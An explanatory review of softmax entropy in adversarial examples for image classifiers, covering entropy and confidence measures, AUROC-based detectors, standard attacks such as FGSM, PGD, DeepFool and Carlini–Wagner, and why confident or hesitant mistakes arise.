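# Softmax entropy of adversarial examples, and whether low-confidence ones are easier to detect

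## What does softmax entropy measure, and how does it describe a misclassification?

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a probability for each class it was built to recognise. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make the classifier give a wrong class. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the best-known case, in which a network correctly labels a photograph as a panda, but labels it a gibbon with high confidence after the attacker adds a pattern too faint to notice.

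Softmax entropy is a single number computed from the probabilities a classifier assigns to the classes. It is close to zero when nearly all the probability is on one class and large when the probability is spread over many. A classifier still returns these probabilities when it is fooled, so researchers often use entropy to measure how confident a mistake is. *AEGIS* (2026) recounts that early detectors of adversarial examples relied on softmax probabilities and entropy because their designers assumed that adversarial changes reduce confidence, which is true for some attacks but badly wrong for others.

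### From logits to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier with K classes produces K real numbers, z_1 to z_K, known as logits. A logit may be negative, and the K logits need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Each p_i is positive, and the K probabilities sum to 1. The class with the largest logit also has the largest probability, and the model predicts that class.

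Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, because the ratio of two probabilities is p_i / p_j = exp(z_i − z_j). Adding 5 to every logit changes nothing, but multiplying every logit by the same factor can change the probabilities a lot. Suppose there are ten classes, with one logit at 2.2 and the other nine at 0. Since exp(2.2) is about 9, the top class has a probability of about 9 / (9 + 9) = 0.5. Doubling every logit raises this to about 81 / (81 + 9) = 0.9, although the order of the classes stays the same. The probabilities therefore depend on the scale of the logits as well as on which class leads, and nothing in the formula guarantees that predictions with a probability of 0.9 are right nine times in ten.

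### Entropy, confidence, margin and distance from uniform

Confidence, in this literature, usually means the largest of the softmax probabilities. Its other name is maximum softmax probability, or MSP. The logit margin is the logit of the predicted class minus the logit of the runner-up; by the ratio formula above, it equals the logarithm of the top probability divided by the second one. Both of these quantities look only at the head of the list. Entropy uses all of it:

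H(p) = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k

The term −ln p_k measures how surprising class k would be, and H averages that surprise over the classifier's own probabilities. Natural logarithms give H in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). H ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to ln K, when every class has probability 1/K. Because the maximum depends on the number of classes, raw values are hard to compare between datasets. An entropy of 2.30 is the maximum for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, but only a third of the maximum for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes (ln K = 6.91).

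Some papers work with the distance from the uniform distribution u instead, in the form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It carries the same information, since

KL(p‖u) = Σ_k p_k ln (p_k / (1/K)) = ln K − H(p).

A classifier's softmax output has zero entropy when it is as far as possible from uniform, and training a network to make its output more uniform is the same as training it to raise that output's entropy.

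Four possible outputs of a ten-class classifier show how these numbers relate.

| Output over ten classes | Confidence | Logit margin | H (nats) | KL from uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 on one class, the rest spread evenly | 0.99 | 6.79 | 0.08 | 2.22 |
| 0.5 on each of two classes | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 | 1.61 |
| 0.5 on one class, the rest spread evenly | 0.50 | 2.20 | 1.79 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 on every class | 0.10 | 0 | 2.30 | 0 |

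The two outputs with a top probability of 0.5 have the same confidence, but their entropies differ by 1.10 nats. The two-way tie is more certain by entropy, because eight classes have zero probability. It is less certain by margin, because the slightest change in the probabilities would change the predicted class. An output can also have both higher confidence and higher entropy than another. An output with 0.6 on one class and the rest spread evenly has an entropy of 1.55 nats, compared with 0.69 for the two-way tie.

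Confidence limits how much entropy can vary. For a fixed confidence c of at least 0.5, entropy is lowest when one other class holds all the remaining probability and highest when that probability is spread evenly over all the other classes. The difference between these extremes is (1 − c) ln(K − 1), where K is the number of classes. With ten classes, the difference is 1.10 at a confidence of 0.5 and about 0.02 at a confidence of 0.99. Whether a researcher reports entropy or confidence therefore hardly matters for very confident predictions, though it does matter for less confident ones.

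With two classes, entropy and confidence always rank inputs identically. If the confidence is c, which is at least one half, the other class has probability 1 − c and the entropy is −c ln c − (1 − c) ln(1 − c). Its derivative with respect to c is ln((1 − c)/c), which is negative whenever c exceeds one half, so entropy falls as confidence rises. The logit margin also gives the same ranking, since c = 1 / (1 + exp(−margin)) with two classes. Entropy can therefore outperform confidence as a score only when there are three or more classes.

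Softmax entropy H does not depend on the true label, and shuffling the probabilities among the classes leaves it unchanged. With ten classes, a prediction at 0.99 has an entropy of 0.08 whether it is correct or incorrect, if the other nine classes share the remainder equally. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, does depend on the true label because it is −ln of the probability on the true class. It is 6.80 for the incorrect prediction at 0.99 but only 2.30 for a uniform output. An adversarial example can therefore have a very high loss and almost no entropy. Low-entropy (or high-confidence) adversarial examples give nearly all the probability to one wrong class, while high-entropy (or low-confidence) ones spread it over two or more classes. Different spreads can have the same entropy. An entropy of 0.69 may come from an even split between the right class and a wrong one, or from a wrong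 class at about 0.865 with the other nine sharing the remainder equally.

### Perturbation budgets and two families of attack

Wiyatno and colleagues require that an adversarial example still look to a human like a valid input. Researchers make this measurable by setting a perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. Under the L∞ norm, a budget of 8/255 means that no colour value of any pixel may change by more than 8 steps on its scale from 0 to 255. An L2 budget instead limits the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, which permits large changes to a few pixels. In the white-box setting, the attacker has complete access to the network and can compute how each pixel affects the output. A minimal-perturbation attack, such as DeepFool, uses this access to look for the smallest change that alters the predicted class. A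 loss-maximising attack, such as projected gradient descent (PGD), uses the whole budget to make the classifier as wrong as possible. PGD repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls the image back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. It tends to produce confident mistakes because it keeps raising the loss after the image crosses the boundary between two classes, whereas a minimal-perturbation attack stops just past the boundary and tends to leave the classifier with low confidence.

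### Detectors, thresholds and AUROC

A detector computes a score for each input and flags the inputs whose score lies beyond a threshold. The simplest detector flags an input if its MSP is at or below some value δ. *Igeood* (2022) uses this rule as a baseline for spotting inputs unlike the training data. An entropy detector instead flags inputs whose entropy is above a threshold.

Setting the threshold requires only clean data. One computes the entropy of many clean inputs and picks the value that 95% of them fall below. The false positive rate, the share of clean inputs that the detector flags, is then 5%, so long as future clean inputs resemble the sample. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, use a cut-off of this kind, counting an unfamiliar input as detected if it is more uncertain than 95% of the training data. The detection rate is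 the share of adversarial inputs beyond the threshold, and one has to measure it separately for each attack. A 5% false positive rate can be too high where attacks are rare. If 10 inputs in 10,000 are adversarial, the detector raises about 500 false alarms and at most 10 true ones.

Most papers report the AUROC to avoid choosing a threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. For attacks, it is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. This adapts an interpretation that *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) gives for inputs from classes absent in training. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

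AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. *Which Models Are Innately Best at Uncertainty Estimation?* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2022) illustrates this with two imaginary stock-market classifiers. Model A is right 95% of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.95. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. B's confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones perfectly, while A's does no better than chance, even though A is more accurate and its confidence matches its accuracy exactly.

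A detector with a good AUROC can also miss many of its targets at a tolerable false positive rate. In one experiment, *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017) used the MSP to detect CIFAR-10 photographs given to a classifier of house-number digits (the SVHN dataset). The AUROC was 88.0%, but with the threshold set to accept 95% of the digits, the detector caught only 42.0% of the photographs.

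An AUROC below 0.5 means the score ranks the two groups the wrong way round. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) attacked fourteen CIFAR-10 classifiers with ten steps of PGD under an L∞ budget of 8/255 and tested whether low MSP separates attacked images from clean ones. The AUROC was 0.023, which means that in about 98 of 100 random pairs of an attacked and a clean image, the classifier was more confident on the attacked one.

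For that attack, one can legitimately reverse the rule, flag the most confident inputs, and report an AUROC of 0.977. But the reversed detector would flag the clean images with the most confident predictions first and miss every low-confidence adversarial example. Papers also differ in how they write the score. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists the MSP itself, rather than its negative, as the score of its confidence baseline, and sets the threshold on validation data. Comparing two AUROCs therefore requires knowing whether each detector flags high or low confidence. An AUROC near 0.5 can also occur when the two groups have very different scores. If half the adversarial inputs are more confident than any clean one and the other half are less confident than any clean one, the AUROC is exactly 0.5, although a rule with two thresholds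 would separate the groups completely.

### Is entropy a better score than the maximum probability?

Entropy might be a better detector than the MSP because it uses all the probabilities rather than only the largest. Most existing comparisons use natural inputs, either images from classes absent from the training data or ordinary images that the network misclassifies.

For unfamiliar classes, entropy usually has a small advantage over the MSP. *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) reported gains from replacing the MSP with entropy in otherwise unchanged networks, but considerably larger gains from training the network to produce high-entropy outputs. In a broader 2022 study, Galil and colleagues tested 484 publicly available ImageNet classifiers. For each one, they sorted thousands of unfamiliar classes by the classifier's average confidence in them, then built eleven levels of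 difficulty with 1,000 classes each. They built the levels once using the MSP and again using entropy, so that neither score would face a test tailored to the other. The median classifier did better with entropy at eight of the eleven levels; the exceptions were levels 7, 8 and 9, near the hard end. They found the same pattern in the 2023 version, which covered 525 classifiers.

In *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026), entropy was only slightly better than the MSP at detecting images from outside the training dataset. The paper compares six training losses for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on images from two other datasets. With the standard cross-entropy loss, entropy reached an AUROC of 86.24% on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs from a hundred other classes, and the MSP reached 86.06%. On SVHN the figures were 88.40% and 88.16%. These gaps are smaller than the spread between training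 runs, which was about half a point on CIFAR-100 and more than three points on SVHN. But entropy scored higher for all six losses on both datasets, by 0.15 to 0.54 points, so the advantage is probably real, though too small to change what a detector can do.

For ordinary mistakes, the order tends to reverse. Kalita and Singh tested sixteen combinations of dataset and pretrained network, each with one newly trained output layer, and measured how well each score separated correct predictions from incorrect ones. The MSP averaged 0.876, the logit margin 0.874 and entropy 0.870. Entropy led only on a set of retinal scans with four classes, by 0.782 to 0.778. In a larger benchmark by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, simple scores based on the output probabilities also did best at this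 task, for both convolutional networks and vision transformers.

A plausible explanation is that an ordinary mistake mostly involves two classes with similar probabilities, and the way the remaining probability is divided among the other classes adds noise. An image from an unfamiliar class may resemble many classes a little, in which case that division is informative. Either way, the differences are small enough that if one score fails on adversarial examples, there is reason to doubt the other too, particularly where predictions are confident and the two scores are nearly equal.

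### Ambiguous data and missing knowledge

High entropy can have two different causes, which Pearce and colleagues explain using a network that classifies handwritten digits. If a digit looks halfway between a 1 and a 7, the network should be unsure, as should a person, and more training would not remove the uncertainty. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which arises because the classes overlap. If the same network receives a picture of a shirt, it should be unsure because its training data contained nothing relevant to shirts. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and could be reduced with more or different data.

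Softmax entropy is much better at identifying an ambiguous digit, such as the scrawl, than an unfamiliar input, such as the shirt. Training on digits that people sometimes confuse teaches the network to divide its probability between them, but ordinary training doesn't require it to lower its confidence far from the data. In Pearce and colleagues' geometric description, the training images form clusters in the network's final layer, and the softmax divides the space between them with boundaries. An unfamiliar input receives unusually low confidence only if it lands closer to a boundary than nearly all the training images do. If it lands in an empty region well to one side of every boundary, its entropy is low, even though no training image was near it. A detector that estimated the density of the training clusters would flag such an input.

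In practice, softmax detects unfamiliar images better than this account implies. If it captured no epistemic uncertainty, its AUROC for detecting them should be 50%, but Pearce and colleagues cite results between 75% and 99% across datasets and architectures. They attribute this partly to the later layers of deep networks, which learn to respond to the distinguishing features of the training classes. An unfamiliar image rarely contains those features in the usual combinations, so it tends to produce weaker activations. Weaker activations shrink the logits, which spreads out the probabilities. But this effect is a by-product of training on natural images, and Pearce and colleagues deliberately exclude adversarial inputs. An attacker searches for an input that produces the activations of the wrong class, and has no reason to keep them weak.

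The entropy of a single softmax output combines both kinds of uncertainty in one number. If the scrawl and the shirt both get probabilities of 0.5 on "1" and 0.5 on "7", both have an entropy of 0.69, and no function of those probabilities can distinguish them. An adversarial image on the same boundary would also have an entropy of 0.69. Separating the causes requires more than one prediction for the same input. For instance, one can run several networks on it and measure their disagreement as mutual information.

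## Why are some adversarial examples confident and others hesitant?

The entropy of an adversarial example depends mostly on what the attacker optimises and when the attack stops. It also depends on the network, which determines how far the logits move for a given change to the image.

### Entropy along the path of an attack

Take a classifier with two classes, and let t be the logit of the wrong class minus the logit of the right one. The wrong class then has probability 1 / (1 + e^−t) and the right class has the remaining e^−t / (1 + e^−t). Putting both into the entropy formula gives

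H(t) = ln(1 + e^−t) + t · e^−t / (1 + e^−t)

A clean image that the network classifies correctly has a negative t, and the attack increases t. Entropy rises to its maximum of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 at the boundary, where t = 0, and then falls symmetrically because H(−t) = H(t). The curve is flat at the top, so an attack that barely crosses the boundary leaves the entropy close to its maximum. Entropy falls fastest at a margin of about 1.5, and for large margins it is roughly (1 + t)e^−t, which quickly approaches zero.

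With more than two classes, let t be the lead of the predicted (wrong) class over the runner-up. This margin bounds the entropy but no longer determines it. Entropy is lowest when the top two classes hold all the probability, which gives the two-class value. It is highest when all K − 1 other classes tie for second place, and (K − 1)e^−t then replaces e^−t throughout the formula.

| Margin t | Two classes (also the minimum for any K) | Maximum, 10 classes | Maximum, 1,000 classes |
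|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 6.91 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 1.89 | 6.90 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 6.40 |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.0045 | 0.48 |

A margin of 5 means near certainty with two classes, but with 1,000 classes the output can still be almost uniform. Similarly, when two classes tie at a boundary, the other classes can still hold some of the probability. Suppose two logits are 5 and all the others are 2. With ten classes, the tied pair has 83% of the probability and the entropy is 1.37, about twice the two-class value. With 1,000 classes, the pair has only 4%, because the small probabilities of the other 998 classes add up, and the entropy is 6.83. If the other 998 logits were 10 below the pair instead of 3, the pair would have 98%. The entropy of an example on the boundary therefore depends on how far the remaining logits are below the tied pair.

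### Attacks that stop at the boundary

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) starts from a linear classifier with two classes, which predicts according to the sign of w·x + b. The attacker can find the smallest change that fools this classifier exactly, by projecting the image at right angles onto the surface w·x + b = 0, where the two classes tie (*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, 2018).

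A deep network isn't linear, so DeepFool treats it as linear around the current image and repeats the projection. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) sets out the steps. Let f_ℓ be the network's score for class ℓ, and ℓ_0 the original class. For each other class the attack estimates the distance to its boundary, |f_ℓ − f_ℓ0| / ‖∇f_ℓ − ∇f_ℓ0‖₂, and chooses the nearest. It then moves the image by

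x_(k+1) = x_k + (|f_ℓ(x_k) − f_ℓ0(x_k)| / ‖w_k‖₂²) · w_k, where w_k = ∇f_ℓ(x_k) − ∇f_ℓ0(x_k)

If the network were truly linear, this step would raise f_ℓ − f_ℓ0 by exactly the size of the gap and leave the two scores equal. The loop ends once the predicted class is no longer ℓ_0, and DeepFool is not designed to widen the margin further, so the result usually lies just past a tie, near the top of the entropy curve. But the method is a heuristic for deep networks, so a step can overshoot and leave a larger margin than it would in a linear network. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) notes that DeepFool has no targeted version, so the attacker also cannot choose which wrong class the network predicts.

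Carlini and Wagner reach a similar place through optimisation. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), they choose a target class T and search for an image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′), where f(x′) = max( max_(i≠T) Z(x′)_i − Z(x′)_T , −κ )

Z(x′)_i is the logit of class i, and c sets the relative weight of the two terms. The function f measures how far the target class's logit is below the highest other logit. With κ = 0, the setting that Carlini and Wagner use for their own attacks, f falls to zero when these two logits are equal and can't go lower. Moving the image further would only increase the distance term, so the best solution is where the logits are equal. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) reports that the default setting generally gives examples close to the decision boundary, and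 that high-confidence examples generally lie further from it.

### Choosing the margin with κ

When κ is positive, f keeps falling until the target class leads by κ. If c is large enough to outweigh the extra distance, the solution has a margin of about κ and, with two classes, an entropy of about H(κ). Raising κ from 0 to 5 therefore lowers the entropy from 0.69 to 0.04 with the rest of the attack unchanged. A larger κ also requires a larger perturbation. Where the network is roughly linear, the image must move an extra κ / ‖w‖₂ past the boundary, with w the gradient of the logit difference. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) also links a larger κ to higher confidence, and calls the examples produced with a large κ high-confidence adversarial examples.

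*Explainability and Adversarial Robustness for RNNs* (2019) attacks a classifier that sorts network traffic into attacks and benign connections. An example exactly on the boundary would be unreliable because the network between attacker and victim adds noise to packet timing. The study therefore requires the benign class to lead by 0.2, which gives it a probability of 55%. This margin lets the example survive some noise, but by the formula above its entropy is still 0.688, only slightly below the 0.693 of a perfect tie.

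κ is a goal and the optimiser may miss it. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) varied κ on CIFAR-10 and found that confidence in the wrong class rose with it, though not consistently. Average confidence was highest at a κ of about 1,000 and not at the largest setting, while a κ of about 10 was already enough for almost 100% at very high attack strength. The second result agrees with the table, since a margin of 10 over nine rivals guarantees a confidence of at least 0.9996. A margin of 1,000 may well be out of reach for the network's logits. In that case f never reaches its floor, and where the image ends up depends on c and the number of steps rather than on κ.

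### Attacks that use the whole budget

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It makes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇_x J(θ, x, y))

J is the training loss, θ is the network's parameters and y is the true label. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) describes the attack as changing every input value by the same amount, ε. The attack has no stopping rule, so the step may end short of the decision boundary, just past it or far beyond it.

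The 2014 paper argues that networks are too linear to resist such a step. In a linear model, the effects of changes to individual pixels add up. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If changing one value by one unit shifts the logit gap between a wrong class and the right one by 0.1 on average, an ε of 8/255 shifts the gap by 3,072 × 0.1 × 8/255 = 9.6. That would turn a correct prediction with a margin of 5 into an incorrect one with a margin of 4.6. In one of the paper's experiments, a maxout network (one whose units output the largest of several linear functions) misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM examples, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

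A larger attack budget does not always make networks more confident. In *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) attacked all 6,466 distinct networks in NAS-Bench-201, a catalogue of small image classifiers that share a layout but differ in their internal connections. For FGSM on CIFAR-10, they used ten budgets from 0.1/255 to 8/255, plus 255/255, which lets any pixel take any value. As the budget grew, average confidence fell on images the networks still classified correctly. On misclassified images, it rose up to a certain budget and then fell.

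The drop has at least two plausible causes. FGSM computes its direction at the clean image, and this direction becomes a poor guide to the loss over a long step. The set of misclassified images also changes with ε. At tiny budgets it contains mostly images that the network would have misclassified anyway. Larger budgets add images that were still classified correctly after smaller steps, and these may give less confident errors. Separating the two effects would require following the same images as ε increases, which an average over misclassified images doesn't do.

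PGD deals with the outdated direction by recomputing the gradient at every step:

x_(n+1) = Π( x_n + α · sign(∇_x J(θ, x_n, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π moves the image back inside the budget. The L2 version divides the gradient by its length instead of taking its sign. PGD normally runs for a fixed number of steps. In *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense*, Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran PGD on CIFAR-10 for 20 steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. Four steps in a constant direction reach the edge of that budget, so the other sixteen mostly serve to find a point within it that is worse for the classifier.

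Neither FGSM nor PGD has entropy in its objective, and a high loss is compatible with high entropy. With ten classes, a network could give the true class almost no probability and divide the rest evenly among the other nine, for an entropy of ln 9 = 2.20. The reason this rarely happens lies in the gradient:

∇_x J = Σ_(k≠y) p_k (∇_x z_k − ∇_x z_y)

Each term points towards one wrong class and is weighted by that class's current probability, so the most probable wrong class has the most influence on the next step. Once that class has nearly all the probability, the attack is in effect widening the gap between it and the true class. As its probability approaches 1, the others approach 0, and entropy falls as a side effect.

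An attacker can also aim for one class directly. Jung and colleagues used a version of PGD that lowers the loss for the class the network considers least likely. As this loss approaches zero, so does the entropy, because the loss is zero only when the target class has all the probability. The untargeted loss gives a weaker guarantee. With ten classes, a loss of 10 means that some wrong class leads the true class by at least 10 − ln 10 ≈ 7.7 logits, but another wrong class could be equally likely.

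### Low entropy as a regular property

Ma and colleagues use the term "low-entropy prior" for the idea that networks often misclassify adversarial examples with low-entropy predictions, and that stronger attacks lead to lower entropy. They base a defence on this idea. It first alters a suspicious image to raise the entropy of the network's prediction, then alters it again to lower the entropy, in the hope that the network will predict the right class.

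For the first part, they sorted images by entropy and measured the error rate at each level, using PGD on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On clean images, the error rate rose with entropy. On attacked images, it was high even at very low entropy, so low entropy is no evidence that an attacked image was classified correctly. These error rates do not show how many adversarial examples have low entropy, because an attack that succeeds on every image produces a 100% error rate at every level, however the images are distributed. Their comparison of seven attacks, including FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, provides better support, since most of the average entropies were low.

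Their evidence for the second part comes from the same comparison. They plotted entropy against attack strength on each dataset and found a significant negative correlation. But they define strength as the classification loss on the finished example, so the result follows partly from the definition. With two classes, the loss of a misclassified example is t + ln(1 + e^−t), which rises with t while H(t) falls, so the correlation has to be negative. With more classes the link is looser, but a negative correlation is still expected. A cleaner test would vary only the budget of one attack. Their comparison includes budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, but the correlation pools them with differences between attacks.

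Loss is also a poor measure of whether an attack works. On an undefended ResNet-18 (a standard convolutional network), both PGD and Carlini–Wagner reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 0.00%. Yet Ma and colleagues report that PGD and FGSM examples differed markedly in entropy from clean images, while DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner examples differed less. On CIFAR-100, the entropies of DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner examples overlapped with those of clean images. These two attacks stop at the boundary, where entropy is high, but the network classified only 65.56% of clean CIFAR-100 images correctly, so many of its clean predictions were probably hesitant as well.

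The defence gives mixed evidence that these differences matter in practice. Ma and colleagues added it to an existing method that repairs images using an auxiliary task. When that task was to reconstruct the image, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 14.2 points against PGD but only 0.9 against Carlini–Wagner, as one would expect if the defence works by undoing confident mistakes. When the task was to give consistent predictions for transformed copies of the image, the gains were 11.0 and 11.9 points. These similar gains suggest that the defence does more than undo confident mistakes.

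### The same attack on different networks

An attacker who sets κ chooses the margin directly, and the perturbation needed to reach it depends on the network. PGD fixes the perturbation budget instead, so the same budget can produce confident mistakes on a network where it yields a large margin and hesitant ones on a network where it yields a small margin.

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of training a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Supervised training used the cross-entropy loss. Adversarial training added FGSM examples with a budget of 3/255. Reinforcement learning drew a class at random, half of the time from the network's own output probabilities and half of the time from all ten classes equally, and raised that class's probability only if it was correct. If the network gives the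 correct class probability p, the chance of drawing it is 0.05 + 0.5p. On average, each update is therefore the supervised update multiplied by that chance, with considerable random noise added.

The network trained by reinforcement learning had a higher mean entropy under attack than the other two. Zou and colleagues illustrate the contrast with the outputs (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) for supervised training and (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) for reinforcement learning, which have entropies of 0.11 and 1.09. Because these outputs are invented and the second is almost uniform, the difference between their entropies should not be taken as the measured size of the effect.

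Their explanation is that PGD makes less progress on the reinforcement-learning network. During an attack on the supervised network, successive gradients pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. On the other network it was low or even negative, at around −0.2. The gradients were also shorter, about 0.1 compared with 0.6. Since L2 PGD takes steps of fixed length, shorter gradients mean that each step raises the loss by less. Inconsistent directions limit how far the image travels, because the squared distance after τ steps is

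R² = Σ_i ℓ_i² + 2 Σ_(i<j) ℓ_i ℓ_j ⟨u_i, u_j⟩

where ℓ_i is the length of step i and u_i its direction. The main experiment used 250 steps of 0.3 and a budget of 7.0. Steps in a constant direction would use up that budget after 24 steps. If the directions were unrelated, the cross terms would average out and the whole run would cover only about 0.3 × √250 = 4.7.

This explanation implies that the high entropy depends on both the network and the attack. The reinforcement-learning network may be no less confident about adversarial images in general, and PGD may fail to find the ones it misclassifies confidently. The accuracy results suggest this. Under L2 PGD, the reinforcement-learning network kept 55.77% accuracy and the supervised one 5.00%, but the gap was much smaller under APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size (16.71% and 15.42%), and under L∞ PGD at 8/255 (15.76% and 13.35%).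 Examples made on the supervised network also reduced the reinforcement-learning network's accuracy to 8.29%. Measuring entropy under these stronger attacks would show whether its mistakes still have high entropy.

The L2 attack itself may also have been weak. In the same study, a ResNet-18 with ordinary supervised training kept 46.08% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 7.0. Ma and colleagues reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 0.00% with L∞ PGD at 8/255, and no perturbation within that limit has an L2 length above 1.74. The two networks were trained separately, but the gap suggests that the L2 attack missed many adversarial examples well within its budget. The adversarially trained six-layer network kept only 4.96% accuracy under the L2 attack, no better than its ordinary counterpart, so comparing the two is weak evidence about the entropy of a network whose adversarial training does protect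 it at the budget in use.

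## What can be inferred from the entropy of an adversarial example, and what cannot?

Researchers often call an adversarial example strong if the classifier gives the wrong class high confidence, and weak if the confidence is low. Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018), in *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, object to this usage and note that the field has no clear definition of a strong example. Researchers usually take high entropy, like low confidence, to mean that an example lies just past the decision boundary and is easy to undo, and low entropy to mean that it lies far beyond the boundary and is likely to fool other networks too.

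This reading goes from entropy to logit margin, from margin to distance, and from distance to strength. Low entropy guarantees a large margin. For instance, an entropy of 0.01 or less requires a margin of at least 6.6, however many classes there are. But the margin can also be large when entropy is high, because many unlikely classes can together hold most of the probability.

This reading has some support when only the budget varies. When Kalita and Singh raised the PGD budget from 2/255 to 8/255 on the same fourteen networks, the AUROC for detecting attacks by low MSP fell from 0.370 to 0.023, so predictions on attacked images became more confident relative to those on clean ones. Problems arise when researchers compare different attacks or networks, or treat entropy as measuring something other than the spread of the probabilities.

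### Softmax saturation

Computers store probabilities with limited precision. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a positive number smaller than about 6 × 10⁻⁸ to 1 gives exactly 1, so with two classes the top probability rounds to 1 once the margin between the logits passes about 17. In 64-bit arithmetic, this happens at about 37. Beyond these margins, the attack can keep raising the top logit without changing the recorded confidence.

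Entropy saturates later than confidence because floating-point numbers are much closer together near 0 than near 1. At a margin of 20, the runner-up's probability is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ and adds about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to the entropy. This is enough to rank examples if the software keeps it, but a table that rounds entropy to three decimals will show zero.

Ozbulak and colleagues demonstrated saturation with a photograph of an arctic fox, which a ResNet-50 labelled correctly with a confidence of 0.99. They turned it into three adversarial examples that the network labelled "radio", each with a confidence of 1, although their top logits were about 100, 500 and 4,000. Among genuine images in the ImageNet validation set, the highest logit for any class was about 52, and the highest for "radio" was about 23. They call such examples over-optimised, because the attack continued long after the confidence reached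 its maximum.

The attack repeatedly moved the image along the gradient of the target logit. It kept the pixel values valid but did not otherwise limit the perturbation, so an attack with a limit of 8/255 may not reach such extreme logits. The examples still show that very different logits can produce a confidence of 1.

Natural images can also have similar softmax confidences but very different logits. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026) compare two CIFAR-100 images with confidences of 1.0 and 0.998. The network classified the first correctly but ranked the true class of the second 27th. Their alternative score, ln Σ_k exp(z_k), is close to the top logit when one class dominates. It was 32.49 for the first image and 14.08 for the second. The pair is an illustration, but across the test set the score also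 tended to be lower for images whose true class ranked lower.

Saturation seems to make unfamiliar natural images only slightly harder to detect. Pearce and colleagues divided all logits by 10 before computing entropy, which makes saturated outputs distinguishable again. This didn't change the average AUROC of ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch, and raised that of pre-trained networks by only 0.3 points. An attacker can produce much more extreme logits than natural images do, so this result may not carry over to adversarial examples.

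### Examples optimised for several classes

An attacker can also produce extreme logits while keeping confidence low. Ozbulak and colleagues did this by raising the logits of two wrong classes, c and d, together:

x_(n+1) = x_n + α∇_x z_c + β∇_x z_d

One attack raised the logits of two classes together, giving the less probable class the larger multiplier at each step so that neither could take all the probability. Starting from a picture of an apple, it produced a series of examples whose top logit rose while the confidence fell. When the other classes have much lower logits, confidence in the leading class can stay just above 0.5. Raising the logits of more classes together would lower it further.

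Suppose a ten-class network gives one adversarial example logits of 8.0 and 7.6 for the top two classes and −5 for the other eight. It gives a second example logits of 100 and 99.6 for the top two and 0 for the other eight. Both examples have a confidence of 0.60 and an entropy of 0.67, because the top two logits differ by 0.4 in each case and the other classes have almost no probability.

Ozbulak and colleagues support this with a lemma that raising the top class's logit does not raise its probability if another class's logit rises by more. The lemma also requires that the remaining classes have little probability to lose. With three classes, changing the logits from (1, 0, 0) to (3, 2.5, 0) raises the top probability from 0.58 to 0.60, although the second logit rose by more than the first. Their adversarial examples meet this condition once two classes dominate the other 998.

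The phrase "close to the decision boundary" is ambiguous. An example from DeepFool usually lies near a boundary with the original class, so a small change can restore the correct prediction. An example optimised for two wrong classes lies near the boundary between them, so a small change may only switch the prediction from one wrong class to the other. Entropy cannot distinguish these cases because it does not depend on which classes hold the probability. The gap between the predicted class's logit and the true class's logit can distinguish them, but calculating it requires knowing the true class.

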